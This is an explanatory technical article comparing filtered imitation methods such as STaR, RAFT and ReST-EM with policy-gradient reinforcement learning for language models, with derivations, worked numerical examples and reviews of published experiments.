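# Training language models on their own selected outputs: is it reinforcement learning?

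## What it means to train a model on its own best outputs

To train a language model on its own best outputs, developers give it a set of questions, collect several answers to each, score them, and train the model further on the high-scoring answers as though a human expert had written them. They then collect new answers from the improved model and repeat the process. A general name for such methods is filtered imitation. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the training that follows a model's initial training on web text, Lambert (2026) lists WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the influential projects that used filtered imitation, and notes that it has no standard implementation and no accepted explanation for why it works so well. The Chinese company DeepSeek used it between two stages of reinforcement learning for its reasoning model R1. Near the end of the first stage,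 its researchers sampled answers from the model, filtered them into a training set of about 800,000 examples, and trained on that set before returning to reinforcement learning.

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, a reward signal scores the action, and training makes high-scoring actions more frequent. Lambert's simplest example is a thermostat that at first switches the heater on and off at random, receives +1 whenever the room is within two degrees of the target, and after many trials learns a sensible rule. Filtered imitation also scores outputs and makes high-scoring ones more frequent, but its training step imitates good examples. Researchers disagree about whether this combination is reinforcement learning because they define a few terms differently.

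### The model as a policy

A language model produces text in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token, given the prompt and the tokens so far, and a sampling program draws one. Multiplying these probabilities together gives the probability of a whole answer y to a prompt x:

π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) · π(y₂ | x, y₁) · π(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂) · …

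In reinforcement learning, a policy, written π, is a rule that assigns probabilities to actions in a given situation. A language model is a policy whose actions are answers, and its parameters, the billions of adjustable numbers inside it, are written θ. Suppose a weak model answers the prompt "What is 17 × 6?" only with 102, 96, 112 or 92, each with a probability of 25%. Those probabilities are its policy for that prompt. The base model is the policy before the loop of sampling and training begins.

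Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on chosen text. Each step changes θ to make that text more probable. The calculation uses the logarithm of the probability because it turns the long product above into a sum with one term per token. For example, fine-tuning on the answer "102" might raise its probability from 25% to 50%, and so its log-probability from −1.39 to −0.69. Fine-tuning minimizes −E[log π(y* | x)], where y* is the text to copy and E is the average over the training set. *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2025) calls this "behavior cloning on expert demonstrations". The formula has no term for the quality of y*; whoever assembles the training set judges that beforehand.

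### Where the score comes from

A reward is a number attached to an answer, higher for a better one. For some tasks it can come from a verifier, a program that marks an answer right (1) or wrong (0). *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) uses puzzles that start with a range of integers, apply a few filters and transformations, and ask for a count, a sum or a median. The verifier looks for the last integer on an answer line, or failing that elsewhere in the text, and compares it with the known result. The reasoning doesn't affect the score, so a lucky guess gets the same 1 as a sound derivation.

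Many tasks, such as Lambert's example of writing a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, have no result to check against. For these, developers show people pairs of answers, record which one they prefer, and train a second model, called a reward model, to predict the preference. The reward model gives any answer a graded score. It is a stand-in for human judgment and inherits the gaps and biases of its training data.

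### The objective and its gradient

Reinforcement learning seeks the policy with the highest average reward:

J(θ) = E[r(x, y)], with y drawn from the policy π itself.

In the multiplication example, where a verifier provides the score, J is the probability of answering 102, which is 0.25. General reinforcement learning deals with long chains of situations and actions, but in the usual language-model setting, as Lambert explains, an episode is one prompt and one complete answer, and the model receives a single reward at the end.

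To improve J, training needs to know how it changes with θ. The difficulty is that θ enters through the probabilities of the answers and not through the rewards. The solution is a small identity from calculus: the gradient of a probability equals the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. Hence

∇J = Σ r(y) · ∇π(y) = Σ π(y) · r(y) · ∇log π(y) = E[r · ∇log π].

This is the policy gradient. The factor ∇log π is the direction in parameter space that increases an answer's probability fastest. The reward r scales the step in that direction, so a negative reward reverses the step and a reward of zero cancels it. The average E is over answers from the policy itself, so training can estimate it by sampling answers, scoring them and averaging the products of r and ∇log π. REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm, does this and needs no value function, a second model that more elaborate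 algorithms use to predict future reward.

Suppose training can change only one number in the weak model, the raw score for 102, which the model converts into probabilities together with the raw scores of the other three answers. Raising this score increases the log-probability of 102 at a rate of 0.75 and lowers that of each wrong answer at a rate of 0.25. If the reward is 1 for 102 and 0 for a wrong answer, sampling 102 gives a gradient estimate of 0.75 and sampling a wrong answer gives zero. The average is 0.19, but a single sample estimates it poorly because three draws in four give zero.

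A baseline b is a number subtracted from the reward to reduce this noise. With a baseline of 0.25, the average reward, a sampled 102 gives 0.75 × 0.75 = 0.56, and a wrong answer gives (−0.25) × (−0.25) = 0.06. The average is still 0.19, but the variance falls by more than half. The average doesn't change because probabilities always sum to one, so the baseline's contribution, b · Σ∇π, is the gradient of a constant, which is zero. The baseline also gives a wrong answer a negative weight, so the update pushes its probability down.

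Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), the REINFORCE variant that DeepSeek used for R1, uses the mean reward of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. It subtracts this mean from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. When the answers are all right or all wrong, the differences are all zero and the prompt doesn't affect that step.

The average in J is over the current policy, so samples become outdated when θ changes. Training is on-policy when its samples come from the current model. Taken strictly, this requires new answers after every step, as Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning*. In practice, researchers take several steps on one batch and reweight the samples to correct for the change in the policy. Lambert notes that the term is also used more loosely to cover anything that the same edition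 of the model generated. Filtered imitation is on-policy only in this loose sense, since all the answers in a round come from the model as it was when the round began.

### How far the model has moved, and how varied it remains

KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. For distributions P and Q it is

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P · ln(P/Q),

in units called nats, and it is zero only when the two are identical. Suppose training raises the probability of 102 from 25% to 97% and leaves 1% for each wrong answer. The divergence of the new policy from the old one is 0.97 × ln(0.97/0.25) + 3 × 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.25), or about 1.22 nats. Swapping the two policies in the formula gives 2.08, so the order matters. Many reinforcement-learning recipes subtract a multiple of the first figure from the reward, which holds the policy near its starting point.

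The two kinds of training also differ in the order of the arguments in the KL divergence. Lambert shows that ordinary fine-tuning minimizes KL(data‖policy), which penalizes a policy for giving little probability to anything in the data. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimizes KL(policy‖ideal), where the ideal is the starting policy with its probabilities tilted toward high reward. This penalizes a policy for giving answers that the ideal policy would rarely give. Filtered imitation has the first form, but its data are selected from the model's own answers, so the contrast with reinforcement learning is less sharp than it is for a dataset that people wrote.

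Entropy, H = −Σ π · ln π, measures how spread out a policy's answers are. Four equally likely answers have an entropy of ln 4, or 1.39 nats. After the training just described, entropy is 0.17 nats, and a model that always gave the same answer would have an entropy of zero. Falling entropy is fine if the repeated answer is right. But a policy whose entropy falls early rarely produces unusual answers for the score to reward. Xiong and colleagues saw entropy drop quickly when they trained only on correct answers.

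### The loop

Filtered imitation repeats a cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning. Researchers choose a set of prompts and sample several answers to each from the current model; Lambert gives 10 to 30 or more as typical of successful implementations. A verifier or reward model scores the answers. The researchers keep the ones that the verifier accepts, or the highest-scoring ones, and fine-tune the model to raise their log-probability. Each pass through the cycle is a round, and the next round samples from the newly trained model. In one set of experiments, Chaudhry used 100 prompts, about a third each easy, medium and hard for the base model, and drew 192 answers per prompt, or 19,200 in all. Discarding wrong answers and exact duplicates left 7,961 to train on, only 595 of them from the hard prompts. The Self-Taught Reasoner (STaR), reward-ranked fine-tuning (RAFT) and reinforced self-training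 (ReST) are versions of this cycle that differ in how they sample, how they select and which copy of the model they retrain.

### The question

The last step of a round is the same operation as fine-tuning on human demonstrations. Its formula contains no reward, but the reward determined which answers the model is trained on. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, emphasize this selection and conclude that such fine-tuning maximizes a lower bound on the reinforcement-learning objective. Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025), in *RL in Name Only?*, start from a reinforcement-learning algorithm, GRPO, and argue that, as developers apply it to language models, it reduces to filtered fine-tuning repeated on fresh samples.

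Experiments do not yet favour one description. In Xiong and colleagues' tests, an improved version of RAFT averaged within 0.2 percentage points of GRPO across three mathematics benchmarks. Chaudhry tested a single small model on the counting puzzles and found that GRPO scored 10.9 points higher than one round of filtering on the same prompts. Three rounds of filtering closed only 3.2 points of that gap. The experiments differ in task, model and how often the filtered method drew new samples, so they do not contradict each other outright.

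A definition could settle the part of the dispute that is about naming. But developers need to know whether the two procedures exert the same optimization pressure, meaning whether they move a model's outputs toward higher scores equally far and in the same direction. This involves four questions, and the answer to one may not apply to the others.

The narrowest question is whether fine-tuning on the selected answers changes the parameters in the same direction as a policy-gradient step on the same samples. A difference would most obviously come from the wrong answers, because filtered imitation discards them, while a policy gradient with a baseline lowers their probability.

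Two updates can also have the same direction but different sizes. Keeping the best of 64 answers selects more strongly than keeping the best of four, and several passes over the kept answers change the model more than one pass does. There may be a limit to how far a single batch can move the model. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) argues that an objective without negative examples encourages the policy to stay close to the one that generated its data, so progress stalls without new samples.

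Repeating the process may widen or close any gap left after one round. In Chaudhry's comparison, the three-round loop sampled from an updated model two or three times, depending on whether the first draw counts, while GRPO did so 300 times. Small differences could accumulate over 300 updates, or falling entropy could leave later rounds with little new to select.

Finally, the score may be wrong. A verifier that checks only the last integer accepts a lucky guess, and a reward model may give long or flattering answers too high a score. Both procedures train on answers the model has produced, and reinforce a bad answer if it scores highly. Overoptimization is the stage at which the measured score rises while true quality falls. The two procedures may reach it after different amounts of training, or at different distances from the base model.

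## How the main methods sample, select and retrain

Researchers applied the cycle of sampling, selecting and fine-tuning to board games before applying it to language models. The original experiments date from 2017 to 2023 and used models far weaker than today's. Their scores are out of date, but developers still use the designs.

### Imitating a tree search

*Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search* (Anthony, Tian and Barber, 2017) introduced expert iteration and tested it on Hex, a board game in which two players place stones and each tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The method pairs an apprentice with an expert. The apprentice is a neural network that assigns a probability to every legal move in a single calculation. The expert is a tree search, a slower program that explores possible continuations before choosing a move.

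Their expert ran 10,000 simulated games for each move. Each simulation starts at the current position and moves down the tree of positions that earlier simulations have explored. At each position s, leaving aside one refinement, it takes the move a with the highest value of

r(s,a)/n(s,a) + c · √(ln n(s) / n(s,a)) + w · π(a | s) / (n(s,a) + 1).

Here n(s) is the number of visits to the position, n(s,a) is the number of times the search has tried the move, and r(s,a) is the total reward from those tries, so r/n is the move's average result so far. The square-root term favours moves that the search has tried relatively few times. The last term adds a bonus based on π, the probability the apprentice gives the move. With the weight w at 100, a move to which the apprentice gives 50% receives a bonus of 50 before its first try but only 0.5 after 99 tries, so the simulated results gradually outweigh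 the network's guess. Beyond the explored part of the tree, the simulation plays random moves to the end of the game and then updates the counts along its path. After all the simulations, the search chooses the move it tried most often.

In each round of expert iteration, the apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions, and the expert searches from each one. A new apprentice then learns to predict the search's output from the position alone. Adding this network to the search formula makes the expert stronger for the next round. In one test, a search with the apprentice's help won 97% of its games against the same search without it, whereas a search with twice as many simulations won only 56%.

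Anthony and colleagues tried two ways of training a network to copy the expert. The first copies only the chosen move a*, using the loss −log π(a* | s), the same loss as ordinary fine-tuning. The second copies the share of simulations that each move received. If the search tried three moves 6,000, 3,000 and 1,000 times, the network learns to give them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. Both networks predicted the expert's chosen move about equally well, but the one trained on shares was about 50 Elo points stronger, enough to win roughly 57% of games against the other. Training on shares penalizes the network less for confusing two moves that are almost equally good. Most of the language-model methods copy whole answers and weight them all equally, so they lose this information about how the alternatives compare.

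They also compared expert iteration with REINFORCE, starting both from the same network. Over five training runs each, expert iteration played better after the same number of network evaluations, and its results varied little between runs. This experiment provides little evidence about filtered imitation, because the search examined thousands of continuations that REINFORCE never sampled. The final program won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former computer Olympiad champion, when both ran 10,000 iterations per move, and 59.3% when MoHex ran 100,000. The games used a 9×9 board, smaller than tournament boards, and a stronger version of MoHex existed but was not available for the match.

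DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go without human examples, used an independently developed version of the same algorithm. It too trained its network on the share of the search that each move received, but with about 100,000 times more computation and a much deeper network. It also replaced the current expert only after a new one had beaten it. AlphaZero later extended this approach to chess and shogi.

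### Replacing the search with an answer check

A language model has no short list of legal moves, and no rule of the game decides whether an argument has won. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, took expert iteration as an inspiration but dropped the search. Their Self-Taught Reasoner needs a large set of questions with known answers and a few worked examples, such as ten, that include rationales, meaning written-out reasoning that leads to the answer. The worked examples go into the prompt so that the model reasons in the same style. One round has four steps:

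1. The current model writes one rationale and one answer for every question, taking the most probable token each time.
2. A program compares each answer with the known one and keeps the rationale if they match.
3. For each question that the model got wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and ask for a new rationale. If this one ends in the correct answer, they keep it and delete the hint from the training example.
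4. They fine-tune the original model on everything they have kept, and the result becomes the current model for the next round.

In the third step, called rationalization, the model is given the correct answer as a hint and writes an explanation that leads to it. For the question "Where do you put your grapes just before checking out?", for example, the hint marks "grocery cart" as the correct option. The training example leaves out the hint, as though the model had found the answer unaided. Without this step, the model learns nothing from questions it fails, and it stops improving when it solves no new ones.

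The fourth step restarts from the original model to avoid overfitting, which means fitting the training questions so closely that the model does worse on new ones. So only the training data carry progress from one round to the next. Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that discarding wrong answers resembles a policy gradient that gives those answers a reward of zero.

The researchers tested the method on GPT-J, a public 6-billion-parameter model. One task was to add two numbers of up to five digits while writing out the working. With worked examples in its prompt, GPT-J got fewer than 1% of two-digit sums right. After one round it got 32%, and after 16 rounds accuracy across all lengths was 89.5%. A copy of GPT-J fine-tuned on 10,000 sums without the working reached 76.3%. Without rationalization, the model improved in stages, and generally did poorly on sums of one length until it could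 do sums one digit shorter.

STaR's best-known result is on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge. GPT-J scored 36.6% with worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after fine-tuning to give the answer directly. With STaR, it scored 68.8% without rationalization and 72.5% with it. A version of GPT-3 about 30 times larger, which other researchers had fine-tuned to answer directly, scored 73.0%. The two models differed in method as well as size, since the small one wrote out its reasoning and the large one did not. The researchers also ran the loop until accuracy levelled off and reported the best score on a development set, which probably overstates the method's accuracy a little.

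The gains were smaller on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with 7,473 training questions. STaR scored 10.7%, compared with 5.8% for direct fine-tuning, and rationalization contributed only 0.6 points.

On CommonsenseQA, which has five options per question, a guess passes the check one time in five. Zelikman and colleagues found accepted rationales that only asserted that the chosen option had the required property. Even so, the average quality seems to have risen with training. Twenty crowdworkers compared rationales from before and after training, on questions the model had answered correctly both times, and were 30% more likely to rank the later ones higher.

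Sampling several varied answers per question can provide more training data. Raising the temperature, a sampling setting, makes unlikely tokens more frequent and the answers more varied. Zelikman and colleagues tried temperatures of 0.5 and 0.7 in place of rationalization and consistently got worse models, because more of the correct answers came from bad reasoning. Later methods nevertheless sample at 0.7 or above.

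### Many attempts at each question

In *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023) used a procedure they called rejection-sampling fine-tuning. They first fine-tuned models from Meta's LLaMA family on the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Each fine-tuned model then wrote 100 solutions to every training question at a temperature of 0.7. A program discarded solutions with a wrong final answer or a wrong calculation. From the rest, it kept one solution for each distinct list of equations, counting 3 + 4 = 7 and 4 + 3 = 7 as different. The researchers added these solutions to the human-written ones and used the combined set to fine-tune the pre-trained model, which had not yet been trained on GSM8K solutions. They did this only once.

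The table gives percent accuracy on GSM8K's test questions and the average number of distinct correct solutions each model produced per training question.

| Model | Human solutions only | Plus its own samples | Distinct solutions per question | Plus samples from five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 35.9 | 41.7 | 5.25 | 49.1 |
| LLaMA2-7B | 41.6 | 47.5 | 5.19 | 51.2 |
| LLaMA-13B | 43.0 | 49.1 | 5.26 | 51.4 |
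| LLaMA2-13B | 50.0 | 54.8 | 5.29 | 55.3 |
| LLaMA-33B | 54.6 | 54.5 | 2.78 | 57.9 |

Training on their own samples raised the accuracy of the four smaller models by about five or six points but did not improve the largest, LLaMA-33B. LLaMA-33B had the highest pass rate, with an average of 88.7 correct solutions in 100 attempts, compared with 53.3 for LLaMA-7B. But its correct solutions were mostly repeats, which Yuan and colleagues attribute to overfitting on the training questions. A model with a high pass rate can therefore supply little new training material. When Yuan and colleagues kept all the repeats, accuracy hardly changed and training took much longer.

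Pooling samples from all five models raised the average to 13.65 distinct solutions per question and helped every model in the table. But a 7B model that trains on pooled solutions is partly copying stronger 13B models, so its gain from 41.7% to 49.1% is not evidence of what a model can learn from itself. Leaving LLaMA-33B's samples out of the pool made almost no difference, and LLaMA-7B then reached 49.3%, the figure in the paper's abstract. The paper lists GPT-4 at 92.0% for comparison.

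A high temperature may have helped here and harmed STaR because the filter on calculations removes some solutions that reach the right answer by a wrong route. Yuan and colleagues' generators had also learned from thousands of human solutions, while GPT-J had only a few worked examples in its prompt.

### Ranking answers by a learned score

A verifier is no use when the task is to hold a helpful conversation, so Dong, Xiong and colleagues (2023), in *RAFT*, selected answers with a reward model. They started from a LLaMA-7B model that they had fine-tuned on replies that people preferred. The reward model matched the human choice on 75.48% of reply pairs outside its training data.

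Each round of reward-ranked fine-tuning takes 2,048 prompts and samples K answers to each, with K set to 8, 16 or 32. A reward model scores the answers, and the highest-scoring answer to each prompt enters the training set. Training makes two passes over this set, starting from the current model rather than an earlier copy, and the updated model generates the answers for the next round. Training continued until the reward stopped rising, which took 10 to 12 rounds for the larger values of K and 15 to 18 for K = 8.

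Because the method ranks answers, it keeps exactly one for every prompt, even if all K are poor. A verifier instead keeps no answer for a prompt on which every attempt failed. Ranking also ignores the size of the differences in reward, so an answer that wins by 0.1 counts as much as one that wins by 3. Dong and colleagues also tested a KL penalty, which subtracts a multiple of log(π/π₀) from each reward before ranking, where π₀ is the base model. The penalty reduced both the KL divergence from the base model and the final reward.

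On test prompts, RAFT with K = 32 raised the starting model's average reward from 0.772 to 2.294. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that limits the size of each update and uses a second model to predict reward, reached 2.077. RAFT took 7.05 hours and the fastest PPO run took 8.7. When people compared answers to 100 prompts, they preferred RAFT's on 66 and PPO's on 14, and called the other 20 ties.

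The comparison favours RAFT in two respects. Memory limits forced the researchers to train only a small set of added parameters for PPO, while RAFT updated the whole model. The PPO run in the headline comparison also had a strong penalty for diverging from the starting model. With half the penalty, PPO reached a reward of about 2.16, compared with 2.143 for RAFT with K = 8 at the same sampling temperature. RAFT's lead in the human evaluation also narrowed, to 44 wins against 32 for PPO, although PPO's text became less fluent by an automatic measure. The experiment shows that a simple loop can match a constrained PPO setup, which is a weaker result than the headline figures suggest.

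### Raising the threshold, restarting from the base

Sampling takes a lot of compute, so a single batch of answers should support as much training as possible. Reinforced self-training (ReST), which Gulcehre and colleagues introduced in 2023 and tested on machine translation, separates sampling from training. In the Grow step, the model generates a set of outputs and a reward function scores them. Several Improve steps then train the model on that set without new sampling, each keeping only the outputs that score above a higher threshold than the last. If three translations score 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.4 keeps two of them and a later threshold of 0.7 keeps one. The model therefore trains on a smaller, higher-scoring selection each time. ReST also mixes human-written outputs into the set, according to *Beyond Human Data* (Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues, 2023).

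Singh and colleagues simplified ReST for tasks with a verifier and called the result ReST-EM, after the expectation-maximization algorithm in statistics. With rewards of 0 and 1, every threshold between the two selects the same answers, so one Improve step is enough. They also left out the human data, and they fine-tuned the base model afresh in every round to limit overfitting and drift from it.

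Their experiments used Google's PaLM 2 models. The models wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,500 competition problems in the MATH dataset, and 64 to each of 2,342 programming problems in the APPS dataset. A mathematics solution counted as correct if it reached the known answer, and a program if it passed the test cases. Training used at most ten correct solutions per problem. Without this cap, an easy problem with 30 correct solutions would have fifteen times the influence of a hard one with two, rather than five times.

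ReST-EM raised test accuracy on MATH by 5.94 points for a smaller PaLM 2 model and 6.34 points for the larger PaLM 2-L. Yuan and colleagues, by contrast, had found that the benefit vanished in larger models. MATH problems are harder than GSM8K's, which leaves a large model more to learn. Another reason may be that ReST-EM first sampled from a model that had not been fine-tuned on human solutions to the same questions and so had fewer memorized solutions to repeat.

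Singh and colleagues also tested whether repeated rounds help. PaLM 2-L reached 41.0% on MATH after two rounds and 41.9% after three. A single round with three times as many samples per problem reached 40.3%, so spreading the same sampling budget over three rounds gained 1.6 points. That gain could be partly noise, because repeating the training runs to measure chance variation was too expensive, and in a related test the model did slightly worse with 4,000 questions than with 2,000. On APPS, most of the gain came in the first round, and later rounds reduced test accuracy.

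Another test compared two models trained on about 5,000 MATH problems, one using a single human solution to each problem and the other using a single correct model-written solution. The model-written solutions gave better results, so the advantage of self-generated data does not come only from its quantity.

| Method | What generates the examples | Samples per prompt | What selects | Filter or weighting | Where retraining starts |
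|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert iteration (2017) | A tree search that the latest network guides | One search of 10,000 simulations | The search's own statistics | Weighting by share of simulations | New network each round |
| STaR (2022) | Latest model, with a hint where it failed | One, plus one with the hint | Match with the known answer | Filter | Original model |
| Rejection-sampling fine-tuning (2023) | Model fine-tuned on human solutions | 100 | Correct answer and calculations, no repeats | Filter | Pre-trained model, one round |
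| RAFT (2023) | Latest model | 8, 16 or 32 | Highest reward-model score | Filter that keeps the best one | Latest model |
| ReST (2023) | Latest model | Several | Score above a rising threshold | Filter | Latest model |
| ReST-EM (2023) | Latest model | 32 or 64 | Known answer or test cases | Filter, at most ten per problem | Base model |

Singh and colleagues write the training objective of ReST-EM as the average of r · log π, which weights each output by its reward r. When the reward is 0 or 1, this amounts to filtering out the outputs with reward 0. Weighting would differ from filtering only if the reward took intermediate values, so that a half-right answer counted half as much as a right one.

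The last column shows where each round of retraining starts, which affects how far the model can move. When each round restarts from the base model, the result is one fine-tuning run away from it, however many rounds came before. RAFT instead continues from the previous round's model, so the model can keep moving further from where it began.

### What remains of the expert

In expert iteration, the expert is a program that finds better moves than the network would choose. After sampling and filtering replace the search, the expert is the model itself with its failures removed:

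expert(y | x) = π(y | x) · r(x, y) / Σ π(y′ | x) · r(x, y′),

where the sum runs over all answers y′ and r is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose a model solves a problem by one correct method 20% of the time, by another 5% of the time, and otherwise fails. The expert uses the first method 80% of the time and the second 20%, and never fails. Removing repeated solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, changes this again to an even split.

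Such an expert cannot produce an answer to which the model gives no probability, and it rarely produces one to which the model gives very little. If a model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, 32 samples have a 3% chance of containing a correct solution and 100 samples have about 10%. A tree search can improve more on its network, because it can follow a move that looks unpromising for many steps and find that it was good. Rationalization was meant to widen the range of solutions available to the filter by giving the model the answer in advance. Singh and colleagues tried it in preliminary experiments and found that it produced many more solutions with a correct answer but faulty reasoning.

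The two kinds of expert also need different information. The rules of Hex determine who has won from any position, so the search can guide the network anywhere. The filter in STaR or ReST-EM needs a known answer or a set of test cases, so it works only on the training questions, and the model has to generalize to new ones. RAFT avoids this limit because its reward model can pick the best of K samples for any prompt. The same procedure could answer users directly, though each reply would require K samples.

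Zelikman and colleagues call their filter a fixed expert, while Dong and colleagues describe an expert that improves along with the model. Both descriptions are correct, because the rule for accepting answers stays the same in every round, but the answers come from a newer model, which may solve questions that earlier versions did not.

Anthony and colleagues identified two limits on how much an apprentice can learn in a round, which are how far ahead the expert is and how closely training brings the apprentice to the expert. With a verifier, the expert is far ahead on questions that the model usually fails but sometimes solves, and not at all ahead on questions it always solves. Dong and colleagues' results illustrate the second limit. Before training, the best of 32 answers from their starting model had an average reward of 3.43. After the whole loop, the model's own answers averaged 2.294.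 If both averages cover comparable prompts, more than ten rounds of imitation did not bring the model up to the expert of the first round.

### Inside current training pipelines

Developers now usually train their strongest reasoning models with the loop as one stage among others, as DeepSeek did between two periods of reinforcement learning for R1. *Hy-Embodied-VLM-1.0* (2026), a report by teams at Tencent, credits DeepSeek for the approach and describes it in more detail. Tencent's model reasons from images and text about physical tasks such as locating objects, planning movements and recovering from mistakes. It has about 30 billion parameters and uses about 3 billion of them for each token.

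Its developers first pre-trained and fine-tuned the model on data that included a few tens of thousands of examples with long written reasoning. They then trained it with GRPO, using groups of 16 answers and rewards that programs could mostly compute from the reference answer. The resulting policy reasoned well, but continuing with reinforcement learning was an inefficient way to extend this to more questions. So they had the policy write four answers to each question from a large pool, and kept only answers that met a minimum reward. Another language model judged whether the reasoning was coherent, free of repetition and based on what the image showed. They also favoured questions on which the four answers agreed, to guard against lucky guesses. About a million examples passed.

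The developers returned to the pre-training checkpoint and fine-tuned it on these examples instead of training the reinforcement-learning policy further. They also included ordinary examples that give an answer without reasoning. They argue that the policy had adapted to a narrow range of outputs by the end of reinforcement learning, and that a fresh start would keep the model's abilities broad. STaR and ReST-EM restart in the same way, but here GRPO replaces the earlier rounds. According to the report, one pass was enough.

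In a second stage of reinforcement learning, the developers trained two copies of the model with GRPO, one on tasks with graded rewards, such as the distance between a predicted point and the correct one, and one on tasks where an answer is either right or wrong. They then merged the two copies' parameters. The final model averaged 65.6 over 38 benchmarks, against 61.2 for the strongest rival of similar size. That score reflects the whole pipeline, including its data and architecture, so it doesn't show how much the filtering stage contributed.

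Filtered imitation also remains common on its own. *Beyond Rejection Sampling* (Deng, Tong and colleagues, 2026) says it is often used to fine-tune models for mathematics, and proposes a variant that puts some rejected attempts back into the training text, followed by a prompt to reflect and a correct solution.

*ReST-RL* (2025), which deals mainly with programming tasks, changes what the filter selects. It uses rewards to pick out promising beginnings of answers. The model writes new continuations from these beginnings and is trained on the continuations with reinforcement learning, so it never imitates the selected text. After training, the method adds a tree search, which uses a learned estimate of future reward to decide which partial answers to extend, much as the expert in Hex did with moves.

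## Where one round of filtering matches a policy-gradient step

When the score is either 0 or 1, a step of fine-tuning on the correct answers changes the parameters in the same direction as a policy-gradient step on the same samples. The proof is short. The policy gradient is the average of r · ∇log π over the model's own answers. With a 0/1 reward, wrong answers contribute zero, which leaves

∇J = E[1(correct) · ∇log π(y | x)],

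where 1(correct) is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. Fine-tuning on the correct answers uses the same sum of ∇log π, but divides it by the number of correct answers instead of the number of all answers. If p is the model's success rate on the prompt, then

fine-tuning gradient = (1/p) · ∇J.

Since 1/p is positive, the two gradients point the same way. Russo (2026) proves this for tasks with any number of steps in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, and notes that adjusting the step size can account for the factor 1/p. The same result appears as a proposition in *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025), and *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) contains a similar derivation starting from a simplified GRPO.

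The proof assumes that the samples come from the same version of the model that the gradient step updates. Zelikman and colleagues listed two ways STaR only approximates the policy gradient. It picks the most probable token each time instead of sampling, which reduces noise but may bias which rationales the model explores. It also takes several gradient steps on one batch of answers, so from the second step on, the samples come from an older version of the model.

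### A prompt with three possible answers

Suppose a model has three possible answers to a prompt. Answers a and b are correct and have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and answer c is wrong and has a probability of 0.6, so the model's success rate is 0.4. Training can change three raw scores, or logits, one for each answer.

Fine-tuning on one answer raises that answer's logit and lowers the others. *Logit Dynamics in Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2025) shows that the gradient for the chosen answer's logit is 1 minus its probability, and the gradient for any other answer's logit is the negative of its probability. The first three rows of the table apply this rule, and the last two combine those rows into the two gradients.

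| | Logit of a (correct) | Logit of b (correct) | Logit of c (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ∇log π for a sampled a | 0.7 | −0.1 | −0.6 |
| ∇log π for a sampled b | −0.3 | 0.9 | −0.6 |
| ∇log π for a sampled c | −0.3 | −0.1 | 0.4 |
| Policy gradient | 0.18 | 0.06 | −0.24 |
| Filtered-imitation gradient | 0.45 | 0.15 | −0.60 |

The policy gradient is 0.3 times the first row plus 0.1 times the second. *On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) uses a quicker formula, which multiplies each answer's probability by its reward minus the average reward. For a, this gives 0.3 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.18. Filtered imitation trains only on correct answers, three-quarters of them a and one-quarter b, so its gradient is 0.75 times the first row plus 0.25 times the second. Every entry is the policy gradient's entry divided by the average reward, 0.4, which makes it 2.5 times as large.

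Both gradients lower the logit of c, although neither uses a sample of c. Probabilities must add up to one, so raising the probabilities of a and b lowers the probability of c. Discarding wrong answers therefore doesn't keep their probabilities from falling.

Subtracting a baseline from the reward makes wrong samples contribute to the gradient again. With a baseline of 0.4, a correct answer has a weight of 0.6 and a wrong one has a weight of −0.4. The average gradient is still (0.18, 0.06, −0.24), but 40% of the downward push on c now comes from samples of c. Updates on individual batches can differ, however. Suppose a batch of four answers contains one a and three c's. Without a baseline, the update lowers the logit of b, a correct answer that wasn't sampled. If the baseline is the batch's mean reward, as in GRPO, the samples' effects on b's logit cancel, leaving it unchanged. Filtered imitation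 therefore makes the same update as baseline-free REINFORCE on every batch, up to scale, but matches GRPO-style updates on a single prompt only on average.

STaR always takes the most probable token. If each answer in the example were a single token, the model would therefore always give c, the filter would reject it, and without a hint the prompt would contribute nothing to training, even though its policy gradient is not zero. Removing repeated solutions, as Yuan and colleagues did, also changes the gradient's direction. With a and b counted once each, the fine-tuning gradient becomes (0.2, 0.4, −0.6), which still raises the success rate but now favours the rarer method.

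Costello, Guo and colleagues (2025) reach the same conclusion about direction in *Think, Prune, Train, Improve*, with a looser argument. They compare fine-tuning on correct answers with a policy gradient that rewards a correct answer with +1 and a wrong one with −1. They assume that a right and a wrong answer have gradients of equal size and opposite sign at the steps where the answers differ. Subtracting the wrong answer's gradient then doubles the right answer's gradient without changing its direction.

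The assumption is false in general. In the table, the gradients for a and c are (0.7, −0.1, −0.6) and (−0.3, −0.1, 0.4). Even with only two possible tokens, the gradients are equal in size only if the model gives each token a probability of 50%. If it gives the right token 90%, the wrong token's gradient is nine times as large.

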